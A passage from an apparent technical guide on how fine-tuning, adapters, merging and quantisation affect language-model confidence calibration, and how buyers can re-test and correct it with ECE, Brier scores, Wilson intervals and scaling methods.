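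Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) has a section on factual hallucinations but none named for calibration. It reports that when the model answers factual questions without sources to consult, it abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. The model's net accuracy score is slightly lower, by less than the margin of error.

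A model's abstention rate is useful, but it measures only how often the model declines to answer, whereas calibration concerns how reliable its answers are at each level of confidence. Two models could decline equally often while one was right on 95% of its most confident answers and the other on 70%. The bank accepts any figure above 0.85, so it needs to know how reliable answers are at those confidence levels, which an abstention rate doesn't show.

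OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, opens with seven findings about the model's safety. They cover cyber capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and behaviour in sensitive settings, but not calibration or abstention. The nine-family review found no calibration figure in Google's documents for Gemini 3.5 Flash or the open-weight Gemma 3. The missing figure for Gemma 3 is notable because its 4B version had the worst calibration after tuning of the six models compared above.

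### What a buyer can take from a release document

A buyer cannot infer calibration from the accuracy scores in these documents. Qwen3 4B gained five percentage points on MMLU between its base version and its chat version, but its ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.242. A buyer who chose the chat version for its higher score would get a model that is right more often but whose confidence is much less informative.

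The description of the training is more useful. If the developer finished the model with reinforcement learning or preference training, as most now do, a buyer should expect overconfidence and scores crowded near 1 until a test shows otherwise. That expectation is a reason to test before choosing a cut-off, but it doesn't indicate how large the error will be. The six models above had very different results from broadly similar kinds of training.

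When a developer publishes a calibration figure, the buyer should first check which version of the model it describes. A customer who assumed GPT-4's 0.007 described the product would have been wrong by a factor of ten. The buyer also needs to know which signal, prompt and questions were used, and whether the figure covers all answer options or only the chosen answers.

Release documents also change after publication. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after release because of a misconfigured evaluation. OpenAI also warns in the model's card that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, since graders, datasets and other details change over time. A buyer who relies on a published figure should keep a dated copy and should not assume that a difference in scores between two cards reflects a change in the model.

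Most models on the market are released without any calibration claim to re-verify. The hospital's supplier can download the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measure both before it tunes anything, but the bank has to work with whatever confidence signals its host exposes. Unless they measure calibration before fine-tuning, they won't be able to tell whether a poor result afterwards came from the original model or from their own training.

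## How a customer's fine-tuning changes calibration

A customer's fine-tuning can make a model's confidence much more or much less reliable, and a calibration measurement from before the tuning doesn't show which. Tuning on many examples tends to calibrate the model for the task in those examples, but it often makes the model's confidence less reliable on other questions. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters that researchers tuned themselves. Many customers also start from a chat model that is already overconfident, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

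### A study of 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* is the broadest study. The researchers fine-tuned six models: the small, older BART and Flan-T5, Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Qwen 2.5 14B. They tuned each model separately for English-to-Afrikaans translation, question answering and school mathematics, using 10,000 training examples for each of the first two tasks and 7,000 for mathematics. They stopped training when results on a small validation set no longer improved, and ran each experiment three times.

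They then compared 12 confidence scores before and after tuning. Some scores came from token probabilities, such as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. Others measured disagreement among answers produced with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that repeated answers differ. Six models, three tasks and 12 scores make 216 combinations.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. After correction for multiple testing, 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. PRR is a ranking measure, so these results don't show how far the confidence numbers themselves drifted.

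The near-even split is also partly an artefact. Some of the 12 scores measure confidence, while others measure doubt, such as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers did not reverse the sign of the doubt scores. Tuning BART for translation raised PRR by 0.209 for average token probability and lowered it by 0.208 for average token entropy. Both changes mean the ranking improved, but the paper counts the second as a decline.

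The total of 90 significant changes is more informative, because reversing a score's sign doesn't affect whether it changed. But some of these changes are measured against a weak baseline. Untuned models often don't attempt the task in the required form, and for two of the models the untuned mathematics result is exactly 0.5 or −0.5 on every score, with no variation between runs, which looks more like a default value than a measurement. The researchers therefore also compared the model after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the finished model. PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two declines were significant.

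The results are more favourable for average token probability alone, which ranked answers better after tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations for translation and question answering in the paper's main table. However, the before-and-after scores in the appendix don't match the main table for several models. For Llama and the smaller Gemma on question answering, they show a decline where the main table shows an improvement. The study is good evidence that a customer needs to check the ranking after tuning, but weak evidence that the ranking is as likely to improve as to get worse.

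The length of training also mattered. When the researchers trained for ten epochs and measured after each one, PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. For Qwen on translation, one confidence score did best in the early epochs and another did best later, so a customer who chooses a score partway through training may end up with the wrong one.

The researchers also varied the number of training examples between 100 and 2,000. With a fixed number of epochs, this made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations. More examples also mean more training steps, so they repeated the experiment with 2,500 steps each time and found significant differences in 13 combinations. At the paper's usual batch size of eight, 2,500 steps amount to 200 passes through 100 examples but only ten through 2,000. Two hundred passes might be expected to raise the model's confidence in all its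 answers, an error that PRR cannot detect.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the scores could pick out correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC fell after tuning in 35 of 72 combinations of model and score, but the sign problem also affects this count. For Qwen, AUROC fell from 0.687 to 0.553 with token probability and rose from 0.317 to 0.461 with token entropy. Both results moved towards 0.5, the value for random guessing, so both scores became less informative, although only the first counts as a fall.

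After tuning, average token probability had an AUROC between 0.465 and 0.639 across the six models. A company that used it to choose answers for human review would have done little better than choosing at random. Tuning was not the only cause, since AUROC ranged from 0.399 to 0.687 beforehand.

### Better calibration on the tuned task

Fine-tuning can bring a model's confidence very close to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tuned two small open-weight Ministral 3 models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. The models were given the reader's earlier reactions, and the probability of the chosen answer served as the model's confidence. The average confidence in the table is calculated from the paper's separate averages for right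 and wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, as released | 49.1% | 0.656 | 0.1650 | 0.281 |
| 3B, tuned | 70.9% | 0.705 | 0.0087 | 0.188 |
| 8B, as released | 53.6% | 0.736 | 0.2004 | 0.294 |
| 8B, tuned | 75.8% | 0.753 | 0.0056 | 0.162 |

The larger model's average confidence hardly changed. Its calibration improved mainly because its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points to match that confidence. Its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, as the difference in average confidence between the two grew from 0.03 to 0.12.

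The conditions were favourable. The researchers trained on 57,185 cases in a single pass. The test readers were not in the training data, but the site and task were the same, and there were only two possible answers. The released models also had a lot of room to improve, since they did worse than a simple rule based on each reader's past share of likes, which was right 59% of the time and had an ECE of 0.064. A supplier with a few hundred radiology reports can't count on the same result.

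Still, the finding agrees with the experiment by Xie and colleagues described earlier, in which supervised tuning greatly improved calibration on the tuned tasks. Neither experiment tested the tuned model on unrelated questions.

### Worse confidence on other questions

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects calibration. They tuned versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions or instructions in Galician. They then gave each version multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

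The table shows changes from the untuned model for full tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and for LoRA adapters. One point on the Brier score is 0.01.

| Tuning data | Method | TruthfulQA accuracy (points) | Brier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Full | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| Invented authors | LoRA | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Chemistry | Full | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | LoRA | −0.6 | +5.2 |
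| Galician | Full | −7.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician | LoRA | −10.7 | +12.7 |

Lower accuracy may account for part of each increase in the Brier score. If a model states the same confidence $c$ for every answer and has accuracy $a$, its Brier score is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = c^2 - a(2c-1)$$

At $c = 0.9$, a fall in accuracy of 13.9 points adds 11.1 points to the Brier score. About three-quarters of the increase after full tuning on the invented authors could therefore have happened even if the model's stated confidence hadn't changed. Users would still be worse off, because answers given at 90% confidence would be right less often. But Prashant and colleagues report neither ECE nor average confidence, so we can't separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of any change in confidence.

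The LoRA result for chemistry is clearer. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which could have raised the Brier score by at most 0.6 points if confidence had stayed the same, but the score rose by 5.2. The model's stated confidence must therefore have become a worse predictor of which answers were right.

The damage depended heavily on the tuning data. With full tuning, the same model lost between 1.4 and 14.7 points on the same test. The researchers deliberately chose tasks the model was bad at, so tuning on more familiar material may do less harm. The Galician figures for full tuning may reflect a copying error, because they exactly match another method's results on all three of the paper's reliability measures.

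### Why tuning changes confidence

Overfitting is the simplest explanation for overconfidence after tuning on a small dataset. Suppose the bank tunes a model on 200 borderline loan applications, of which its officers approved 60%, and nothing in the text indicates which ones. A model that has learned only this base rate assigns "approve" a probability of 0.6, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. But a model trained many times on the same applications can memorise each decision and assign it a probability near 1, which brings the training loss close to zero. On new borderline applications it may be just as confident, although it can't be right more than about 60% of the time, and its ECE would then be at least 0.4.

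*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used this explanation for BERT, an early language model. When sorting newsgroup posts by topic, tuned BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network but had a higher ECE (9.5% compared with 4.0%). This compares two different models, so it doesn't show how tuning changed BERT's calibration, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) still gives overfitting on small datasets as a cause of miscalibration in current models. In the Luxembourgish study, the single pass through 57,185 cases left little opportunity to memorise them, which probably helped calibration.

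Confidence can also rise because fine-tuning raises the probability of text worded or formatted like the training examples, even when the answer is wrong. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, 51% of Llama's answers on the question-answering task gained confidence and lost quality between the first epoch and the end of training, while 12% did the reverse.

The direct evidence that similarity is the cause is weaker. The researchers compared test questions with their closest training examples, but reported results only for BART and Flan-T5. BART's confidence rose slightly with similarity on question answering and mathematics. Flan-T5 showed a weaker link on question answering and none on mathematics. Neither model showed a positive link on translation.

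A third explanation is forgetting, which can leave a model well calibrated on the tuned task but overconfident elsewhere. He et al. studied RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in hidden words. Before tuning, its ECE on that task was between 0.027 and 0.075 on seven collections of text. They then tuned it to recognise pairs of questions with the same meaning, and tested it on similar pairs, on paraphrases from Twitter and on Wikipedia text, for which the task made no sense.

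The tuned model was most confident about the Wikipedia text, averaging nearly 100% confidence after three epochs. Its internal representations of the different kinds of text had become much harder to tell apart, so the model had little basis for distinguishing unfamiliar input from familiar input. Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem.

Prashant and colleagues derive a limit on how much a single training step can harm earlier abilities. For small steps, with learning rate $\eta$ and current training loss $\mathcal{L}$, the increase in loss on old tasks is at most about

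$$C\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Unfamiliar material starts with a high loss, so early training steps on it can do the most damage. The researchers therefore lowered the learning rate whenever the loss was high. After tuning on the invented authors, this reduced the rise in the Brier score from 14.7 to 9.1 points with almost the same accuracy on the new facts. After tuning on chemistry, however, the rise was 2.6 points with their method and 1.4 without it. Two customers with the same data can therefore get different calibration just from their choice of learning rate.

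Averages over a whole test set can hide this kind of damage. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of open models during pretraining, focusing on questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. On quiz questions, it scored Marin 8B's confidence by how much of the model's probability went to answers with the same meaning. Over all questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.886, nearly as good as the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the later versions themselves. On the questions where correctness had changed, the score's AUROC was 0.760 and the estimator's was 0.825. Pretraining differs from customer tuning, but the average in a re-test could hide damage in the same way if tuning changes only a small share of the answers.

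### Adapters, merged models and quantised copies

No one appears to have published measurements of calibration before and after tuning through a commercial service such as Amazon Bedrock, so the bank in the earlier example has to extrapolate from open-weight models, which researchers can examine more easily. Schwager and colleagues included an untuned Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in their comparison but could report only its accuracy because the service did not provide token probabilities.

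There is more evidence on adapters such as LoRA, which leave the original weights frozen, but it is mixed on whether they preserve calibration better than full tuning does. He et al. found that adapters calibrated RoBERTa better than full tuning did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found the two about equal on the same model. In the TruthfulQA experiment above, LoRA raised the Brier score more than full tuning did in all three cases. Lin et al.'s Bayesian version of LoRA cut ECE by up to 84%, which suggests that ordinary adapters can leave a lot of calibration error. A supplier therefore can't skip the re-test on the grounds that it trained only an adapter.

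Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. One method that Prashant and colleagues tested averages the original and tuned weights. With this method, the Brier score rose by 17.5 points after tuning on authors, 1.2 on chemistry and 6.7 on Galician, about as much as with full tuning alone.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) proposes merging to improve the calibration of aligned models, but also shows that it can make calibration worse. The researchers multiplied the difference between the base and instruction-tuned weights of Gemma 3 12B and added the result to the base weights. As the multiplier rose from 1.1 to 2, ECE on one benchmark rose from 0.339 to 0.612 and accuracy fell from 63% to 32%. Few customers would use a multiplier that high, and neither experiment covers merging models that different customers tuned for different tasks.

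Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), quantising from 16 to 4 bits raised ECE from 0.182 to 0.332 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 0.240 to 0.284 for one with 1.7 billion. The models' accuracy fell, but their confidence in their chosen answers stayed about the same.

Other results are broadly consistent with this. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little, with a slight fall at 4 bits. Calibration can still worsen if accuracy drops while confidence stays the same. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that quantisation increases calibration error and that its effects vary between model families.

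*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a method that sets a cut-off for when a model should answer. The error rate stayed below the 10% target at every level of precision, but only because the researchers set a separate cut-off for each quantised version. If the hospital's supplier tests its tuned model at 16 bits and then delivers a 4-bit copy, the hospital is using an untested model.

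### Can a release figure be carried over?

A calibration figure from before fine-tuning cannot be carried over to the tuned model. For the larger Ministral model, the old ECE would have overstated calibration error on the new task by a factor of about 36. If a customer had been subtracting 0.2 from every score to correct that model's overconfidence, and kept doing so after tuning, the correction would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident by about 0.2.

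The direction of change is partly predictable. Calibration will probably improve if the customer trains on many representative examples, makes only a few passes through them and uses the model on the same kind of question. Overconfidence is more likely after many passes through a small dataset, or on questions unlike the training data. *Confident in a Confidence Score* states that the direction cannot be predicted from the untuned model, but it bases this on the near-even split, which the reversed signs partly produced. None of these studies offers a way to predict the size of the change, and a cut-off such as the bank's 0.85 depends on that size.

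Fine-tuning can also improve calibration on some inputs and worsen it on others within a single deployment. The hospital's model might become better calibrated on routine reports like those in its training data, but overconfident on reports about children or from a new scanner. If nine in ten test reports are routine, a good average could hide the overconfidence on the rest.

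## How to re-test calibration after fine-tuning

A re-test measures calibration again on the fine-tuned model, under the conditions in which people will use it. It requires labelled answers, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and the labelling accounts for most of the cost. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the exact model, prompt and settings.
2. Choose the confidence signal that the system acts on.
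3. Build one test set from the intended use and one from outside it.
4. Run the original model and the tuned model on both.
5. Report ECE, the Brier score and a reliability diagram, with their uncertainty.
6. Compare the results with a tolerance set before the test.

### Fix the model, the prompt and the signal

The test has to use the model as it will run in production, with the same weights, number of bits per weight, chat template, instructions and sampling settings, because changing the prompt alone can considerably change the measured confidence. A dated record of these settings lets the fine-tuner check later whether any have changed.

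Small changes of wording also affect measured calibration, though less. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested ten prompts that ask for a stated confidence, using four reasoning models and two datasets. Average ECE ranged from 0.195 to 0.227 across the prompts, so a model held to a tolerance of 0.21 could pass or fail on the wording alone. A tester who tries several prompts should choose among them using questions outside the test set, because the prompt that scores best on the test set will owe part of its score to chance.

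Depending on the prompt, 0.7% to 1.9% of the replies contained no usable confidence figure. The researchers filled these gaps with the average of the other figures in the test set. A live system doesn't have that average, so it is safer for it to send such replies to a person. If it does, the test should also count them as sent to a person.

The tester should measure the same confidence signal that the software uses. If the bank compares token probabilities with its cut-off of 0.85, testing stated percentages doesn't help. The test should also use the same tokens as the software, because the choice of tokens affects the result. Across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, Zollo and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.197 when they averaged token probabilities over the whole response, 0.296 when they used only the tokens of the final answer, and 0.268 for stated confidence. If the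 host doesn't reveal token probabilities, the tester has to use another signal.

### Two test sets and two models

The test set for the intended use should be a random sample of real cases that were not used in the fine-tuning. It should also exclude near-copies of those used, such as a second report on a patient whose first report was in the training data. Cases that arrived after the training data ended are best, since they resemble the cases the model will be used on next. Cases that the tester picks because they are easy to label will probably be easy for the model too.

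The outside set tests for overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, such as the language absent from the tuning data in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The bank's outside set might contain business loans, applications in another language and scans with missing pages. For inputs that have no right answer, as some of these do, the tester only needs to check that confidence is low.

Running the original model on the same questions shows whether a problem came from the tuning. It also makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. The Brier score suits them because each question has its own squared error, so the tester can average the differences between the two models. ECE can't be compared question by question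 because it has no value for a single question.

The tester should count answers in the wrong form separately, or they will make the original look worse calibrated than it is.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a tuned model gives 20 answers at 90% confidence and 16 are right. That is 80%, which looks like overconfidence, but 20 answers are too few to tell. For a share $\hat p$ of right answers among $n$, the Wilson interval is

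$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 16 out of 20 it runs from about 58% to 92%. The true figure could be 90%, so the result cannot rule out good calibration. With 320 right out of 400, the share is the same but the interval is about 76% to 84%, which does rule it out.

The more familiar interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and does badly on small samples. If all 20 answers were right, it would run from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. In one of its simulations with 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Based on his own simulations,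 Arawjo also favours Wilson for right-or-wrong data in small samples, and he advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test set many times, for tests with fewer than 100 items.

Precise estimates require many test answers. If a model is right about 80% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within plus or minus five percentage points takes about 250 answers, and to within plus or minus two points takes about 1,540. The tester needs that many for each confidence level being checked, assuming the answers are independent. Four hundred figures extracted from 20 loan applications are less informative than 400 from separate applications, because one bad scan can spoil 20 of them.

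Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, studied the same problem using a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse. They assumed its probabilities were exactly right and simulated 100 tests with 100 patients each. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

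Riley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that drawing a calibration curve requires at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. For a language model, that would mean 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. The tester has to label more answers for a better model because it gets fewer wrong. A model that is right 72% of the time needs about 715 labelled answers to produce 200 wrong ones, and a model that is right 90% of the time needs 2,000.

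*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* favors calculating the sample size for each model over using a rule of thumb. For the covid-19 model, it calculates that 423 patients are needed to estimate the ratio of observed to expected cases, and 949 to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme. A language model with a different accuracy and spread of scores would need a different sample size, but probably still in the hundreds.

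### What to report

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence, with one point per bin. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The tester should show each point's Wilson interval and number of answers, and place one bin boundary at the system's cut-off. Equal-width bins can be almost empty when scores crowd near 1, and using bins with equal numbers of answers avoids this. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) warn in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* that some choices of bins can hide miscalibration, so the tester should fix the bins in advance and use the same ones for both models.

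ECE can overstate miscalibration in small tests because it adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy regardless of direction, so random errors in different bins don't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence near 0.8, and the tester sorts them into ten bins of ten, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 answers, it is still about 0.03.

The tester can use simulation to estimate how much of a model's ECE is noise. Each run keeps the model's confidence scores, randomly marks each answer right or wrong using its score as the probability of being right, and computes the ECE. If the model's actual ECE is higher than 95% of the results from a thousand runs, it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

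A confidence interval can also be calculated with a formula, which *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives for a squared version of calibration error. The formula holds for large samples. In the simplest case, the number of bins must be well above the fourth root of the number of answers (5.6 for 1,000 answers) and well below the number of answers.

### Setting the tolerance

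The tolerance should depend on how the system uses the scores. The bank, for example, could require that at least 85% of the answers it accepts are right. A limit on ECE alone would be a poor substitute, because the bank can accept far more wrong answers than it planned for even when ECE is low.

A simple rule is to pass the model if the whole Wilson interval lies above 85%, fail it if the whole interval lies below, and label more answers otherwise. The model with 320 right out of 400 fails. The tester should fix the size of any second batch in advance, since a tester who keeps labelling until the interval lies above 85% will eventually pass some bad models by luck.

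A small test can also fail a good model. If a model's true accuracy on accepted answers is 90%, it passes this rule about 86% of the time when the test has 400 accepted answers, but only about 55% of the time when it has 200.

Writing the tolerance down beforehand matters because a team that has already paid for the tuning has a reason to accept almost any result.

### Averages that hide a bad domain

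Suppose the hospital's supplier tests its model on 1,000 reports, and the model gives every answer 0.9 confidence. Of these reports, 900 are routine and 100 concern children. The model is right on 828 of the routine reports (92%) and 72 of the children's (72%). That is 900 right out of 1,000, so the ECE is zero, but the model is overconfident by 18 percentage points on children's reports. The interval for those 100 reports is 62% to 80%, which is entirely below 90%, so chance is not a good explanation for the gap.

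Li and colleagues found that real models can have a lower calibration error on combined subjects than on individual ones. One model's error was 0.02 on five subjects combined, but 3.5 times as high on virology alone. They also found that LLaMA-65B, an older Meta model, had a lower expected calibration error on all 57 MMLU subjects together than on most of them separately.

Part of that difference is probably noise. MMLU has about 250 questions per subject, and with so few questions and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of about 0.06. Li and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and report the same pattern on a larger dataset.

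Li and colleagues also chose a cut-off for accepting answers from Google's PaLM 2 Large, using all subjects together, so that 90% of the accepted answers would be right. When they applied it to narrower mixes of subjects, it reached 90% in only 64% of them. Some shortfalls are unavoidable when the overall figure is right at the target, but good results on one subject don't help a user who asks only about another. They then trained a second model to adjust the scores after seeing 20 unlabelled questions from a mix. This raised the share of mixes that reached the target to 85%, although the system then accepted 80% of the correct answers instead of 88%.

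A tester should therefore list the groups that matter before the test and sample the rare ones more heavily. The tester then has to weight each group by its real share of the work when computing the overall figure. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 95% interval for each, a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated in at least one group about 64% of the time. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for sets of intervals, which here means 99.7% intervals.

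### Correcting the scores

If a model fails the re-test, its owner can often correct its confidence scores without retraining it. The three common methods all use labelled answers to learn a mapping from confidence to accuracy.

Temperature scaling uses a single number. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option. Temperature scaling divides all of these by the same $\tau$:

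$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

A $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme but keeps the options in the same order, so the model still picks the same answer.

Take the 100 answers from the first example, and suppose each question had two options. The model gave 60 answers at 0.9, of which 80% were right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 60% were right. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so a temperature of $\ln 9 / \ln 4 \approx 1.58$ turns 0.9 into 0.8. But it would also lower the 0.6 scores, which were already correct. The temperature that minimizes the logarithmic loss on all 100 answers is $\tau \approx 1.55$. It turns 0.9 into 0.80 and 0.6 into 0.56, and reduces ECE from 0.06 to about 0.017.

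Platt scaling adds a second number, so that it can shift the scores as well as stretch them:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. With $a = 0.547$ and $b = 0.184$, it maps 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.6 at 0.6.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It starts with the observed accuracy at each score and averages neighbouring scores when the higher one has lower accuracy. For example, if answers scored 0.7 were right 75% of the time and an equal number scored 0.8 were right 70% of the time, both scores would be mapped to 72.5%. The method can fit any rising curve, so it can also fit noise when there are few labels.

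Zollo and colleagues compared these methods with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression did significantly better than the other three on raw token probabilities, and about as well as the two scaling methods on scores from a purpose-trained predictor. The researchers fitted the corrections to agreement between repeated answers, so the ranking may differ when corrections are fitted to correctness labels.

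Correcting the scores doesn't make the model more accurate. Once the bank's 0.9 scores become 0.8, none of the 100 answers reaches the 0.85 cut-off, and loan officers have to check them all. The bank can lower the cut-off and accept more errors, or improve the model.

### Why a corrected model needs fresh test data

The Platt correction above has an ECE of zero on the 100 answers used to fit it. This would be true whatever the model's real accuracy, because two adjustable numbers can always fit two groups. The first group had 48 right answers out of 60, which gives an interval of 68% to 88% for its true accuracy. If its true accuracy is 85%, the corrected score of 0.8 is five points too low, and detecting that error requires new answers.

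Zollo and colleagues found that their confidence predictor's average ECE was about twice as high when they trained it on all 400 calibration questions and skipped the correction on separate questions.

The fresh answers should come from the intended use, because corrections don't always work on other questions. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B on one of four question-answering datasets and applied them to the others. On average, ECE was 0.089 higher than on the dataset used for fitting. They explain that a temperature depends on how accurate the model was on the questions used to fit it. A correction can even make calibration worse. Zollo and colleagues fitted one on a set of mathematics problems and tested it on another set, where the corrected scores had an average ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected scores.

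### Using the pretrained model as a reference

Labels are expensive, so several recent methods instead compare the tuned model with the pretrained one, which is often better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* uses unlabelled questions to choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

Matching the tuned model's probabilities to the pretrained model's is a problem when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the tuned model gives B a probability of 0.9, while the pretrained model gives A 0.7 and B 0.2. The 0.2 is the pretrained model's probability for an answer it would not have chosen, and the tuned model is usually more accurate. Matching on such questions can push the temperature up without limit and make the tuned model underconfident, so the method drops every question on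 which the models disagree. For Gemma 3 12B, it cut average ECE over the MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 from temperature scaling with labels. The labelled method had to fit a separate temperature for each subject, probably on few questions.

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight. In the example, the pretrained model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.2, so B gets 29% as much. If the same ratio averages 50% in a few other pretrained models, the question counts $0.29 \times 0.5 \approx 0.14$ times as much as one on which the models agree. On medical exam questions, average ECE for 12 tuned models was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 using only the questions on which the models agree, and 0.051 when the weighted disagreements were included. On mathematics questions,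 the figures for seven models were 0.264, 0.078 and 0.057.

Results also vary widely around the average here. Yi-1.5-34B still had an ECE of 0.103 on the medical questions after the weighted correction, and six models that classified the sentiment of tweets averaged 0.151. A related method in *DiCal* (2026) reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.238 to 0.024, but a 32-billion-parameter model's only from 0.113 to 0.092. Without labels, a customer can't tell how well such a method has worked on its own model.

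Tan and colleagues extended the idea to short free-text answers. They pass the tuned model's answer to the pretrained model and use the average probability the pretrained model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence score. Across five datasets and three models, the average ECE was 0.164 with this method and 0.087 with temperature scaling using labels. On easy trivia the two methods were about equally good for Llama 3.1 8B, but on harder questions about Wikipedia passages the ECE was 0.296 without labels and 0.091 with them. A variant that needs less compute estimates the pretrained model's probabilities from the tuned model's internal states, so it requires access to the weights.

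The approach seems to fail for models that reason before answering. Zollo and colleagues used pretrained Qwen3 models to score the responses of their reasoning versions. AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. Their own method needs no pretrained model. They ask each question twice, record whether the two answers match, and fit an isotonic correction to the matches. This reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. A model that repeats the same mistake will still look reliable, so the method cannot detect errors that tuning has made consistent.

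In all of these experiments, developers rather than customers had tuned the models. A pretrained model contains no information about the bank's lending rules and may itself be badly calibrated on them. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also assumes the reference model is calibrated, and suggests using a small labelled set to choose one when this is uncertain. These methods can reduce the number of labels needed to correct calibration, but the final test still requires some.

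### Free-text answers

A radiology report can be right about a fracture and wrong about its position, so it has no obvious right-or-wrong label. Whoever re-tests the model's calibration has to simplify the report before scoring it.

The most reliable simplification is to test the facts that users act on. The supplier can split each report into questions such as whether there is a fracture and which vertebra it affects, and attach a confidence score to each. If the text can't be split this way, experts can grade it against written criteria with a pass mark set in advance, though both methods lose some nuance.

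Matching answers automatically takes little effort but is crude. For trivia questions, Zollo and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Under that rule, "no fracture" would be marked correct when the reference answer is "fracture".

Another language model can grade the answers, but Arawjo notes that such judges tend to favour long or confident responses. This is a serious problem in a calibration test, because the judge may be most lenient towards the confident answers the bank wants to accept unchecked. In Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong labels, higher agreement with human graders lowered the risk of false findings but did not remove it.

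His remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge approves 880 of 1,000 answers given at 0.9 confidence, which looks like good calibration. Experts then grade a random 100 of them. The judge had approved 89 of these, but the experts approve only 81. The corrected accuracy is

$$0.88 + (0.81 - 0.89) = 0.80$$

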